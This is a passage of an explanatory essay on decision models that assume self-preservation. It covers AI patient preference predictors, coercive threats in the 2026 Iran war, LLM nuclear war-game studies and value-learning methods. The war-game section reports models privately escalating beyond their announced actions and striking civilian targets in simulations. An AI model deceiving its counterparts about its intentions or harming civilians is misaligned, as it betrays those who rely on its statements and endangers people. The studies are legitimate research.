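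*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports that agreement ranged from 33 to 100 per cent across studies relevant to dementia, with a median of 71. One of the studies it lists, a 1994 study of 50 pairs, did find that earlier discussion helped. It also found that not going to church was associated with a 34 per cent increase in accuracy, which is weak evidence, given the small sample, that relatives may find religious patients harder to predict.

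Surrogates can agree with most patients and still fail to recognise any of the unusual ones. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports how 200 pairs of patients and surrogates answered a question about using tPA, a drug that dissolves blood clots, to treat an imaginary stroke.

| Relative's prediction | Patient wants the drug | Patient refuses the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Wants it | 191 | 4 |
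| Refuses it | 4 | 1 |

The relatives were right about 192 of the 200 patients, or 96 per cent, but someone who knew none of the patients and always answered "wants it" would have been right about 195. The relatives identified only one of the five patients who refused. Kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. It was 0.18 for this question and slightly below zero for another.

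This may help to explain why *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, from June 2026, describes relatives as no more reliable than chance, which seems to conflict with the 68 per cent figure. Relatives do better than a coin toss on average, but in the stroke study they did little or no better than chance once the researchers allowed for how common each answer was.

Some patients who aren't Jehovah's Witnesses also put other things ahead of survival. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* reports a study in which most seriously ill patients rated incontinence, or needing a breathing tube to live, as equal to or worse than death. A system that assumed every patient wants to survive in any condition would misjudge many people with no unusual beliefs.

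### Patient preference predictors

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that they suggested surveying large numbers of people about their circumstances, their values and the treatment they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an unconscious patient would want. The inputs could include age, gender, education and religious affiliation.

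A model of this kind doesn't have to assume that people put survival first, because it learns from what they say they would choose. But it can end up making the same assumption if it leaves out the characteristic that distinguishes people who would refuse treatment, or if the survey has no question about the treatment involved.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed a version based on a language model in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). Developers would train an existing model further on material by or about one patient, such as social media posts, so that its answers reflected that patient's values. The model could reveal a commitment that no hospital form records. But years of messages about meals, work and doctors' appointments may contain no evidence of what the patient would die for.

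There is little evidence yet on how well such systems work. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that AI may prove more reliable than relatives, but says research has not yet shown how the two compare. The stroke study shows that a useful comparison would have to report results separately for patients who refuse treatment.

### The unconscious Jehovah's Witness

Jehovah's Witnesses believe that the Bible's commands to abstain from blood forbid transfusions, and many carry a signed card refusing them. Suppose a woman arrives at a hospital unconscious and bleeding so heavily that she will die without a transfusion. The doctors have a few minutes to decide whether to give her one, and they can use a preference predictor.

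The following numbers are invented. Of 10,000 patients who need a transfusion to live, 100 are Jehovah's Witnesses. Ninety of these would refuse blood and ten would accept it, perhaps because they have private doubts. All the other patients would accept it. Eighty of the 90 who would refuse have signed a card refusing blood, and so has one of the ten who would accept. The table compares three rules the hospital could follow.

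| Rule | Correct forecasts | Given blood they would refuse | Denied blood they would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone accepts | 9,910 | 90 | 0 |
| Witnesses refuse | 9,990 | 0 | 10 |
| Witnesses with a signed card refuse | 9,989 | 10 | 1 |

Under the population default, the woman's estimated chance of refusing is 0.9 per cent, the same as any other patient's. Once the doctors know that she is a Witness, the estimate rises to 90 per cent. If they also find a signed card, it rises to about 99 per cent, and if they search and find none, it falls to 53 per cent.

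The second rule makes the most correct forecasts, but it lets ten people who wanted blood die. The third gets one more patient wrong but causes only one such death. Accuracy is a poor guide for choosing a rule because it counts an unwanted transfusion and an unwanted death as equal errors. The Witness who would refuse may consider the transfusion worse, while the one with private doubts certainly would not. Someone has to decide how to weigh the two mistakes, because the weighting can't be inferred from any amount of data about patients' choices.

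Doctors who find no evidence that a patient refuses blood usually give it. In effect, they assume self-preservation, which is reasonable in an emergency because a patient who wanted to live but died without blood cannot be brought back. The assumption becomes unreasonable only if doctors keep to it after learning that the patient refuses.

The woman has already made her decision, and the signed card records it. If the predictor had no information about Witnesses and gave a 95 per cent chance that she would accept blood, the hospital would have reason to check that the card was hers and still reflected her wishes, but it wouldn't be entitled to overrule her. In *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), the Ontario Court of Appeal upheld damages of 20,000 Canadian dollars against a doctor who had given blood to an unconscious Witness carrying such a card, even though it accepted that he might well have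 saved her life.

*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* points out that most people leave no such instructions, and that the instructions people do leave often fail to cover the situation that arises. A refusal of blood is unusually clear because it names the treatment and often states that the refusal holds even if the patient will die.

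### Objections about autonomy

Critics of the original predictor object that it would treat a patient as a member of a demographic group. They argue that decisions should reflect her own values rather than facts about people of her age or race. In the case of the Witness who would accept blood, doctors who relied on a forecast based on her religion alone would let her die for a belief she no longer holds.

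Earp and colleagues' version is partly a reply to this, since it draws on the patient's own words. Defenders can also point out that the alternative is to rely on relatives. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, from April 2026, notes that relatives often predict badly and find the responsibility very stressful. It also notes that these decisions frequently have no medically superior answer, so the choice depends on how the patient would weigh the risks and benefits. If respecting her means choosing as she would have chosen, following the more accurate prediction would show her more respect, even if the less accurate one came from someone who loves her.

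*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, from May 2026, also rejects the personalised predictor. The Witness's case shows how a predictor could be either. If her messages state plainly that she refuses blood, the doctors can read them without a model. If they never mention it, the model has to guess from her other opinions, and its answer may be little better than the demographic one. A defence of the personalised predictor would have to rest on cases in between, where thousands of scattered remarks together indicate a preference that no relative has time to notice. Whether many patients leave such a record is an empirical question.

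People's wishes also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their preferences in unpredictable ways. A model trained on the woman's old posts might reflect a faith she has since left, or miss one she has recently joined. Relatives can make the same mistake, but they may have spoken to her more recently.

Relatives seem open to the idea, with conditions. In interviews for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made such decisions supported using a predictor. The other five said they would not use one, because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient rather than what the patient would have wanted. Many participants thought relatives should have the final say, even over the patient's preferences. Some feared that hospitals would use predictors to deny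 expensive care, or that the predictions would be biased against minorities.

Giving relatives the final say would protect the Witness from a bad forecast, but not from a husband who doesn't share her faith and wants her to live. He might know exactly what she would choose and ask for the transfusion anyway. A more accurate predictor could reveal that he was disregarding her values, but it couldn't stop him.

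In the Ontario case, a doctor who knew about the patient's card caused harm by ignoring the patient's refusal. Preference predictors could also cause harm, but so far they are only proposals.

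## Threats against opponents who may not yield

The court threatened to kill the prisoner unless he renounced his faith, and governments threaten one another on the same reasoning. A threat can be meant to stop an opponent from doing something (deterrence) or to make them do something (compellence). Both depend on a prediction that the opponent would rather give way than suffer the punishment.

Thomas Schelling, an economist whose books of 1960 and 1966 shaped nuclear strategy, studied what makes an opponent believe a threat. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, summarises his argument that weapons alone are not enough. The threatener also has to communicate resolve and limit its own freedom to back down. (Payne cites recent experiments suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible, because people have less control over them.)

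But an opponent can believe a threat completely and still refuse, as the prisoner does. In simplified form, and leaving out the errors that the Boltzmann rule allows for, he yields only if

Y < (p − q) · C

where Y is what he loses by giving way, C is what he loses if the punishment comes, p is the chance of punishment if he refuses, and q is the chance that it comes even if he gives way. The prisoner faces certain death if he refuses and none if he renounces, so p is 1 and q is 0. With C at 10 and Y at 12, he refuses. For Cranmer, on the day of his execution, p and q were equal, so the threat had no force left.

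The self-preservation assumption makes C so large that Y hardly matters. A planner who relies on it expects every credible threat to succeed. If one fails, he will probably conclude that the opponent didn't believe it and recommend a heavier strike. He may also forget about q, because it is easy to assume that an opponent who gives in will feel safe.

Some uses of force don't depend on a forecast of this kind. Schelling distinguished the power to hurt from the power to destroy. An air force needs to know what the other side's leaders value if it demolishes a missile factory to get them to sign an agreement, but not if it only wants to get rid of the missiles.

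### A leader, a regime and a cause

"Survival" is ambiguous when the opponent is a government, because a leader, a regime and a cause can each survive without the others. Suppose a foreign power threatens to bomb a country unless its government gives up a weapons programme. The percentages below are invented.

| Option | Leader survives | Regime survives | Cause survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flee abroad | 95% | 20% | 30% |
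| Accept the demands | 80% | 85% | 25% |
| Refuse | 40% | 60% | 75% |

A threatened leader who cares most about his own life flees, one who cares most about the regime accepts the demands, and one who cares most about the cause refuses. A system that assumes people avoid death would predict that he flees, while an analyst who thinks of the state as a person trying to stay alive would predict that he accepts.

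The leader's choice may not reveal which of these he cares about. Suppose that accepting the demands would cost the regime its most loyal supporters, so that its chance of surviving falls from 85 to 50 per cent. A leader who puts the regime first now refuses as well. To an observer he looks ready to die for the cause, although he is doing what he thinks will keep the regime in power.

Iran's record includes concessions as well as refusals. Ayatollah Khomeini accepted a ceasefire with Iraq in 1988, though he called it "more deadly than drinking poison", according to an essay in Jadaliyya, an online magazine about the Middle East. Moeini (2026) writes that his successor, Ali Khamenei, compromised only when the regime's survival was at stake. In 2013 Khamenei approved the talks that led to a nuclear agreement with the United States, calling this "heroic flexibility". Both decisions suggest that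 Iran's leaders would compromise on their cause to save the regime.

### The dispute over a "martyr state"

Some people have long argued that no threat can deter Iran, because its rulers would welcome destruction. Quillette's *Atomic Jihad* (2025) argues that Iran should not have a nuclear bomb because its leaders see martyrdom as a sacred calling. Michael Oren, when he was Israel's ambassador to the United States, said some Israeli experts believed Iran's leaders might sacrifice half their people to eradicate Israel. The Center for American Progress recounts an exchange in which Congressman Ron Paul pointed out that the United States had tolerated a nuclear-armed Soviet Union. His colleague Allen West replied that this sort of deterrence was "out the window with Iran".

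On this view, Y is so large that no punishment can outweigh it. Diamond, a blogger for the Times of Israel, goes further and claims that some movements see the threat of destruction as an invitation. That would mean they give death a positive value.

Andrew Grotto, a national security analyst, examined the theory in *Is Iran a Martyr State?* (2009). His central objection, as Scoblete reports in *How Bad Arguments About Iran Spread* (2013), is that no government in recorded history has knowingly followed a policy that would directly cause its own destruction. A claim this novel needs strong evidence. According to The American Conservative, Grotto expected the claim's supporters to offer an "avalanche" of evidence, but he found that it had become conventional wisdom mainly through repetition.

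The idea seemed plausible because of Iran's war with Iraq from 1980 to 1988, according to Tabatabai in *How Does Religion Really Influence Iranian Nuclear Policy?*, though she rejects the conclusion that martyrdom governs decisions in Tehran. Rezamand (2010) argues that Iran's leaders reworked certain Islamic tenets during the war to justify human-wave attacks, in which massed soldiers advance on enemy positions despite enormous losses. This is evidence that the leaders were willing to let soldiers die for the state, but it doesn't show that they would accept the state's destruction.

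Iran's nuclear policy also looks more like bargaining than preparation for martyrdom. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) examines the period from 2023 to mid-2025, when Iran could have built a weapon quickly but had not. The study finds that Iran at first saw the programme as a source of leverage, which is useful only to a government that expects to survive long enough to use it.

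Grotto's historical argument is limited because few governments have faced a choice between their cause and their existence. The absence of examples therefore supports a low prior, but not a prior of zero. Someone who fears an Iranian bomb can add that even a small probability matters when the harm is so great. If there were a 1 per cent chance of an attack that killed a million people, the expected loss would be 10,000 lives. But anyone making this argument needs evidence for the 1 per cent and for the number of people that a war to prevent the bomb would kill.

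People who believe that Iran is a martyr state can also explain away any concession. If Iran accepts a ceasefire, they can say that it is waiting for a better moment. This is the opposite mistake to leaving faith out of the model. An observer who allows for no motive except faith has to treat every compromise as a trick.

Public statements can't establish whether a leader is willing to die either, because a leader may gain by seeming willing. The American Conservative's *Revisiting The Martyr-State Myth* quotes the historian Victor Davis Hanson, who thinks a head of state could escape some of the usual rules of deterrence by convincingly announcing a wish for the apocalypse. Schelling called this kind of tactic the rationality of irrationality. An opponent who takes such statements literally may overlook the self-interest behind them.

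The dispute affects decisions about war. FPRI's *Culture and Deterrence* (2006) observes that before both wars with Iraq, those who thought the United States could deter a nuclear-armed Iraq generally opposed war, while those who doubted it leaned towards military action. But if the fear of destruction can't deter a government, bombing is unlikely to frighten it into signing an agreement. Anyone who calls Iran a martyr state should therefore expect a war to succeed only by destroying Iran's weapons or government.

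### Killing Khamenei

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and killed Khamenei, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek analysis from late November (O'Connor, 2026).

Outside analysts have tried to work out what the planners expected. Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) lists three hopes: that the regime would collapse, that it would capitulate, or that the bombing would fundamentally weaken its military. According to Moeini and the *Jadaliyya* essay, Washington hoped to repeat its success in Venezuela, where it had removed President Nicolás Maduro and the remaining government had complied. None of these sources cites a war plan. Ewers and Tabatabai, in *How the Iran War Confirmed, Contradicted, and Complicated U.S. Policy*, say only what the administration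 "appears to have assumed", and add that its objectives changed from week to week.

The killing could not coerce Khamenei himself. It could work if the state was unable to function without him, or if his successors and generals feared being killed next and defected or made a deal. The first is a prediction about institutions, and only the second relies on the self-preservation assumption.

Neither came true. Khamenei's son succeeded him, and Iran fired missiles or drones at all six Gulf Arab states on the first day. It closed the Strait of Hormuz to its adversaries while letting its own oil through, and charged some other ships a toll. In July, sources told Axios that the American commander in the region had informed Washington that he had mostly run out of targets on his list. Chatham House wrote the same month that Iran had kept much the same red lines as before the war and added control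 of the strait. In late November, O'Connor reported that Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few tankers that used the strait.

Many experts had foreseen much of this. Ewers and Tabatabai say that American planners had tested such scenarios for decades, and that analysts expected the regime to outlast its leaders. The analysts wrongly thought that Iran would rely more on allied militias, spare some of its neighbours, and close the strait only as a last resort. But they were right that it would not give in, a conclusion they reached by assuming that the regime cared above all about its own survival.

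### Why Iran did not give in

Moeini, writing four days after the killing, argues that in Shia political thought martyrdom turns a defeat into a moral victory. Khamenei died during Ramadan, while fasting, so his supporters could compare him with Ali, the first Shia imam, whom an assassin struck down during prayers in the same month. Moeini estimates that the death rallied the regime's active supporters, perhaps a quarter of Iran's 93 million people.

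This explains the crowds of mourners better than it explains the government's decisions. It also doesn't show that Khamenei chose to die. He may have accepted the risk or misjudged it, and his supporters would have called him a martyr either way.

The *Jadaliyya* essay puts more weight on institutions. It describes the Islamic Republic as a web in which the Revolutionary Guards, a powerful military force, share power with clerical bodies, one of which elects the supreme leader. Removing one man leaves these institutions in place. The Guards and the clerical establishment also control businesses that have learned to evade sanctions, so they benefit from confrontation. Moeini accepts much of this and says the regime treats individuals, including its leaders, as expendable. A state can survive by treating people this way even if none of its leaders wants to die.

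Chatham House sees Iran's strategy as one of attrition. Iran has chosen targets such as ports and energy facilities, where damage gradually increases the economic and political pressure on its opponents, rather than trying to win on the battlefield. Ewers and Tabatabai agree that Iran need not win militarily as long as it outlasts American resolve. A government following this strategy would refuse to yield because it expected its opponent to tire first, as would any other side with that expectation.

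The three accounts are fairly compatible. Martyrdom may keep supporters loyal, institutions may keep the state running, and both may serve a strategy of attrition. But the accounts imply different responses if the United States offered terms that guaranteed the regime's safety but required it to give up something it called non-negotiable, such as enriching uranium. A government pursuing attrition would accept if it got enough in return, whereas people defending a sacred value might take the offer as an insult, as some settlers and refugees did in the surveys by Ginges and colleagues. The new claim to the strait looks more like a bargaining position than a sacred value, because it appeared during the war and brings in tolls.

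A leader who wanted above all to live might also have refused. Suppose a member of the new leadership thinks he has a 40 per cent chance of dying in an air strike if Iran refuses the American demands, and a 35 per cent chance if it accepts them, because the attackers have already killed officials who favoured negotiation. With death at a loss of 10, the threat gives him a reason worth only 0.5 to accept:

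(0.40 − 0.35) · 10 = 0.5

If he would lose more than that by accepting, he refuses. A guarantee that brought the risk after acceptance down to 5 per cent would raise the figure to 3.5. Moeini and the *Jadaliyya* essay don't use this arithmetic, but both argue that the strikes strengthened Iranians who say that compromise is useless or dangerous. The war is therefore poor evidence that Iran's leaders value something above their lives, and better evidence that a threat can fail when the target doesn't expect yielding to bring safety.

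### What AI did in the war

American forces used AI to help choose targets. O'Connor reports that the first day's strikes relied on the Maven Smart System, intelligence and command software powered by the company Palantir. In March the commander in the region, Admiral Brad Cooper, said his forces were using a variety of advanced AI tools. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* concludes that AI helped them find and strike targets faster.

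One of the first day's strikes hit a girls' school in Minab. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Ewers and Tabatabai put it at 170 people. The Pentagon has not published its findings, but press reports attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. If these reports are right, the mistake was about what the building was used for, not about what Iranians would die for.

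The former officials O'Connor cites think the systems mostly did what their designers intended, despite his headline that AI betrayed the war. Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat, told him that the software is built to generate as many valuable targets as possible and does not address whether more strikes lead to victory. Feldstein thinks leaders confused speed and scale with success. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian casualties, warned that such casualties often come from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up such errors.

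No public evidence shows that an AI system predicted a quick Iranian surrender. The claim has spread mainly through commentators and partisan outlets. *ИИ ошибся в войне с Ираном?* ("Did AI get the war with Iran wrong?"), an article on the Russian news site Nakanune.ru, cites the Wall Street Journal for the claim that a product of the AI company Anthropic drew up the plan for the air strikes. The article's further claim, that President Trump trusted AI to defeat Iran quickly, is the site's own supposition.

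Another Russian site, VPK.name, offers a more detailed theory in *Что пошло не так с разработанным ИИ планом войны в Иране* ("What went wrong with the AI-designed plan for war in Iran"). The article suggests that the AI had absorbed years of Western media coverage and concluded that the Iranian state depended on the ayatollah, a few generals and an underground nuclear laboratory. It presents this as an opinion and supports it indirectly, by citing the resignation of Joe Kent, an American counterterrorism official who, by the article's own account, said nothing about AI planning the operation.

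*AI failed in enemy's war against Iran* (2026), from the Iranian state television channel Press TV, quotes a Revolutionary Guards spokesman who said that American technology, including AI, could not overcome Iran's ideological cohesion and national resolve. The Guards have an obvious interest in making this claim.

The American critic Gary Marcus doesn't share these loyalties, but he has no better evidence. In *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*, he recalls a diplomat's remark that the United States "presumably" used AI in its strategy. Marcus gives sensible reasons to distrust AI for this purpose, such as its tendency to flatter users, but they don't show that anyone relied on it.

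A language model can influence a decision about war even if it isn't used to plan one. *AI-Generated "Intel" Nearly Sparked US War With China* (Walker, 2026) describes a report that a person had written an intelligence analysis using false claims from an AI model. A model's wrong prediction that a foreign leader would back down could reach a government in the same way.

### Language models in war games

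Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of fictional nuclear powers in 21 simulated nuclear crises, against one another and against copies of themselves. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

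The models could choose from 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Eight were concessions, and no model chose any of them in 329 turns. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting position, which made up about 7 per cent of choices. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent reduced its aggression only 25 per cent of the time.

Payne suggests that training may have made surrender hard for the models to learn, or that they treat every concession as ruinous to their reputation. The design of the games may also have contributed. Some scenarios told a player that it might not get another chance, and one of the two leaders was written to be risk-tolerant. Surrendering meant losing the game, and the simulated nuclear wars killed no one. The games had no human players, so they don't show whether people given the same instructions would have conceded more.

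The forecasts are better evidence of what the models assumed about their opponents. Payne placed the actions on a scale where 125 marked nuclear signalling, 450 the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 all-out nuclear war. On average, GPT-5.2 expected its opponents to be 43 points less aggressive than they were, while Gemini expected them to be 55 points more aggressive. Claude's forecasts were almost unbiased. The models therefore did not share a general belief that opponents back down. But when they underestimated an opponent, they did so by between 135 and 179 points on average.

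One of Gemini's mistakes is close to the self-preservation assumption. On the last turn before a deadline, it predicted that GPT-5.2 would use only conventional forces, "fearing my 95% nuclear superiority". GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, which a simulated accident turned into all-out war. The threat had little force because GPT-5.2 would lose the game anyway if it held back, which Gemini failed to consider. In the formula, q had risen almost to p.

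Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's play in general. Without a deadline, it usually showed restraint and lost every game against the other models. With one, it won 75 per cent of its games, partly because opponents had learned to predict restraint. Even a careful study of its earlier moves could have led them to the wrong prediction, because GPT-5.2 made those moves when restraint did not mean certain defeat.

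GPT-5.2 made a different mistake about Claude. Claude often escalated further than it had announced, and GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor judgment, although Claude's private reasoning shows that it was deliberate. Payne calls this projection. GPT-5.2 assumed that Claude shared its values and explained behaviour that didn't fit them as error, as the learner with no term for faith did.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested whom GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 would attack in 90 simulated conflicts. All three chose civilian targets, which international law forbids. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The models also tolerated more civilian harm as a crisis went on. The study measured targets and casualties, so it does not show whether a model would yield or what it expects an opponent to value.

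Such expectations could soon affect real military planning. Drinkall describes Thunderforge, an American military project that aims to use language models to draft operational plans and test them in automated war games. If the simulated enemy gives in too easily, a plan based on threats will look better than it is. If the enemy never gives in, as in Payne's games, planners may dismiss a threat or an offer that would have worked.

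A model also has to distinguish one enemy from another. Payne summarises a 2024 study in which Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts, and their play did not reflect meaningful differences between opponents. A planner who used them could get much the same forecast for a leader who would flee, one who would bargain and one who would rather die.

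## How to build models that allow for self-sacrifice

A model can tell the leader who would flee from the one who would rather die only if it can represent what each of them cares about. The most direct repair is therefore to add the missing values. For the prisoner, a modeller could replace the fixed zero beside renouncing with

U(renounce) = −(F + G + K + X)

where F is what he loses by betraying his faith, G what he loses by deserting his fellow believers, K what he loses if his relatives suffer for it, and X anything the modeller hasn't thought of. The system starts with a range of possible values for each term and narrows them as it observes him. If the total comes to 12, it forecasts refusal at 88 per cent, which is correct.

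Separate terms are useful because an event such as his family's escape abroad can change one without changing another. But the system can learn their sizes only by observing him in situations where the terms favour different choices.

### What breadth costs

X is the difficult term because nobody can say in advance what would raise or lower it. A simple substitute is a catch-all hypothesis that makes no assumptions about motives and treats every refusal rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. If a system assigns 5 per cent probability to this catch-all and 95 per cent to "life outweighs faith", with no other hypothesis about faith, its first forecast of refusal is 2.5 per cent. If the prisoner refuses, the catch-all's probability rises to 99.8 per cent and the next forecast is 67 per cent. After 88 refusals in 100 similar trials, the forecast is 87 per cent, close to the observed rate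 of 88 per cent.

However, the system has learned only how often prisoners refuse in this court. It cannot predict what they would do if the court offered exile or a clerk explained the paper, because it does not model why they refuse.

The catch-all model also predicts weakly. It gives every possible number of refusals in 100 trials the same probability, about 1 per cent. A model with a fixed refusal rate of 88 per cent gives exactly 88 refusals a probability of 12 per cent, and gives 50 refusals less than one chance in a billion billion. Because that model could easily be proved wrong, a successful prediction is good evidence for it. A model that can explain any outcome has to spread its probability over all of them, so no outcome strongly supports it.

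This is a reason to give unknown values a small but non-zero weight. If the 88 per cent model is right and starts with 95 per cent of the belief, those 100 trials cut the catch-all's share from 5 per cent to about 0.4 per cent, so including it does little harm. If the catch-all had all the weight, the system would start by giving every stranger an even chance of choosing death.

### Recognising that nothing fits

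No list of values will ever be complete, so it helps if a system can recognise when all its hypotheses are poor. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm with this ability, which carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The arm could represent three concerns: moving efficiently, staying close to the table and avoiding a laptop. For each of 19 ways of weighting these, it considered nine values of β and updated the probability of every combination as people showed it what to do. If the most likely β was low for every weighting, the robot could flag that the person probably wanted something it could not represent.

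The learner that inferred β = 0 from the prisoners' behaviour used much the same calculation, but in its model a low β meant that the prisoners chose at random. Bobu and colleagues interpret a low β as a sign that the robot's own hypotheses explain the behaviour poorly, as Fisac and colleagues did for robots avoiding pedestrians.

Twelve people guided the arm by hand. When the researchers asked them to avoid the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations produced a high β on the right weighting. When the researchers asked them to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a goal the robot could not represent, its belief spread over all the weightings at the lowest values of β.

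People can also correct a robot by pushing it while it moves. The full calculation is too slow for that, so the robot uses a shortcut:

β̂ = k / (2λ · (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the person's push, u* is the gentlest push that would have had the same effect on the features the robot represents, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the weight on effort. Someone who tilts the cup upright may also lower it slightly. A robot that represents only height treats this as a wasteful way to lower the cup, so β̂ is low and the robot barely changes its weights.

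In a study with 12 more participants, this robot did significantly better than one with a fixed β when the corrections concerned something it could not represent, and no worse otherwise. Participants also reported less unintended learning. They did not rate it as significantly better at understanding them, which makes sense, because it had avoided learning the wrong thing from their corrections but still had not learned what they wanted.

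The method would give the same partial protection in court. Suppose a system considers only the hypothesis "life outweighs faith" and treats β values of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 as equally likely. One refusal raises the probability it assigns to 0.01 from one third to 64 per cent. This would warn an engineer before the court asked the prisoner again, but the system still would not predict that he would refuse.

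A broader hypothesis space can prevent the warning from appearing. When the learner was free to set the value of death, it assigned +2, which explained 88 refusals perfectly and therefore triggered no warning. Bobu and colleagues found the same problem when people started from a different position. Some of those who kept the cup away from their bodies also happened to keep it away from the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. More varied data can expose such a mistake. Even then, the method cannot show whether the list of values or the behavioural model is wrong, so it would not reveal whether people refused out of faith or panic.

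The system also has to respond to the warning. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working jointly with a person might stop and ask, while one that receives occasional corrections might discard those it can't explain and carry on. Discarding a push on a coffee cup does little harm, but a machine that discarded the prisoner's refusal would return to the self-preservation assumption.

### Learning how people choose

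If the behavioural model is wrong, researchers can try to learn one from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. An algorithm that assumes the student plans well may infer that the student likes losing sleep.

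Their alternative was a neural network that takes a map and a set of rewards and produces a policy, so it can imitate whatever planning process a person uses. They tested it on simulated agents moving around 14-by-14 grids. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some misjudged how likely their steps were to go where they intended.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the planner and the reward can't both be learned from behaviour alone, so each version of the method needed an extra assumption. In one version, the researchers supplied the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks. In the other, they supplied no rewards but first trained the network to plan optimally, assuming that people's planning is fairly close to optimal.

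| How the learner modelled the agents | Share of the possible reward it obtained |
|---|---|
| Assumed they were optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed they were Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learned their planning, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learned their planning, starting from optimal | 86.4% |
| Learned their planning, with neither aid | 2.6% |

The network planned imprecisely, which reduced the reward it obtained. For optimal agents, an exact calculation obtained 98.1 per cent of the reward, against 86.9 per cent for the network trained with known rewards. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning people's biases. However, exact calculation helps when the assumption behind it is nearly right, and it averaged only 71.9 per cent over all 12 kinds of agent because it did very badly with some that chose noisily.

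Using known rewards would require somebody to specify what earlier prisoners valued. If that person assigned 0 to renouncing and −10 to death, the network would learn that people in court choose the worse option 88 per cent of the time, and would then infer from the next refusal to renounce that the prisoner wants to live. The training labels would have introduced the self-preservation assumption. Starting from an optimal planner is safer because the network then treats a refusal as serving the prisoner's own ends, provided that it can assign a reward to refusing.

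A known bias can also make behaviour more informative. Chan and colleagues describe an agent beside a hole, with rewards of different sizes on either side. A rational agent backs away whatever the rewards are, while an optimist risks the fall and heads for the larger one, so an observer can tell which reward is larger. The man who thinks the court is bluffing is similar. If he expected certain execution, he would almost always sign, whether renouncing was worth −3 or 0 to him. Since he sees only a 10 per cent chance of execution, he refuses 88 per cent of the time if renouncing is worth −3 to him and 27 per cent if it is worth 0. An observer who knows about his optimism can therefore learn something from his answer about how much he minds renouncing.

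Some people are still learning what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, from May 2026, studies an observer who watches such a person make a long series of choices. In one model, the person's average shortfall from the best fixed choice shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do well by guessing that the latest choice is the best one, but no method is guaranteed to recover how much better it is than the rest. If the person's choices instead settle into the Boltzmann pattern, the observer can also infer these gaps from how often the person chooses each option. So if a recent convert skipped forbidden services at first but now attends every week, the last month is a better guide to what they want than the yearly average. Neither result helps when a choice leads to execution, because the person can't make it repeatedly.

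*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) combines planners that look different distances ahead, in a mixture that depends on the situation. The table shows how often each model's top prediction matched what people did in two simulated road tasks.

| Model | Crossing a road (52 people) | Overtaking on a highway (47 people) |
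|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL method | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Foresight mixture fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Foresight mixture varying with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Plain imitation, with no inferred reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

The inferred rewards stayed close to those from the standard method, with correlations of about 0.75 and 0.86, so better modelling of foresight improved the forecasts without greatly changing the account of what people wanted. Such a model might attribute Cranmer's recantations to fear and an inability to see beyond the next day, rather than to a loss of faith. But it would not infer that he valued his faith if the reward function had no term for it.

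### Asking the right question

A system could also ask the prisoner. In active preference learning, the system asks a person which of two options they prefer, choosing each pair so that the answer is expected to reduce its uncertainty as much as possible. Suppose it assigns equal probability to renouncing being a loss of 6 or of 12 for the prisoner. Asking whether he would renounce to avoid a fine, a loss of 2, is nearly useless, because he would say no 98 per cent of the time if renouncing is a loss of 6 and practically always if it is 12. If the system asks about execution instead, he would say no 2 per cent of the time in the first case and 88 per cent in the second. On average, the execution question provides about 0.66 bits of information and the fine question about 0.01, where one bit would settle which loss is correct.

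In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have a robot choose its questions based on what earlier teaching missed. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may take care to avoid a laptop but pay little attention to how close the cup comes to people. The robot keeps what it learned about the laptop, starts afresh in learning how much distance to people matters, and gives almost no weight to features that a language model classifies as irrelevant, such as an apple on the table. It also tells the person which feature it is unsure about.

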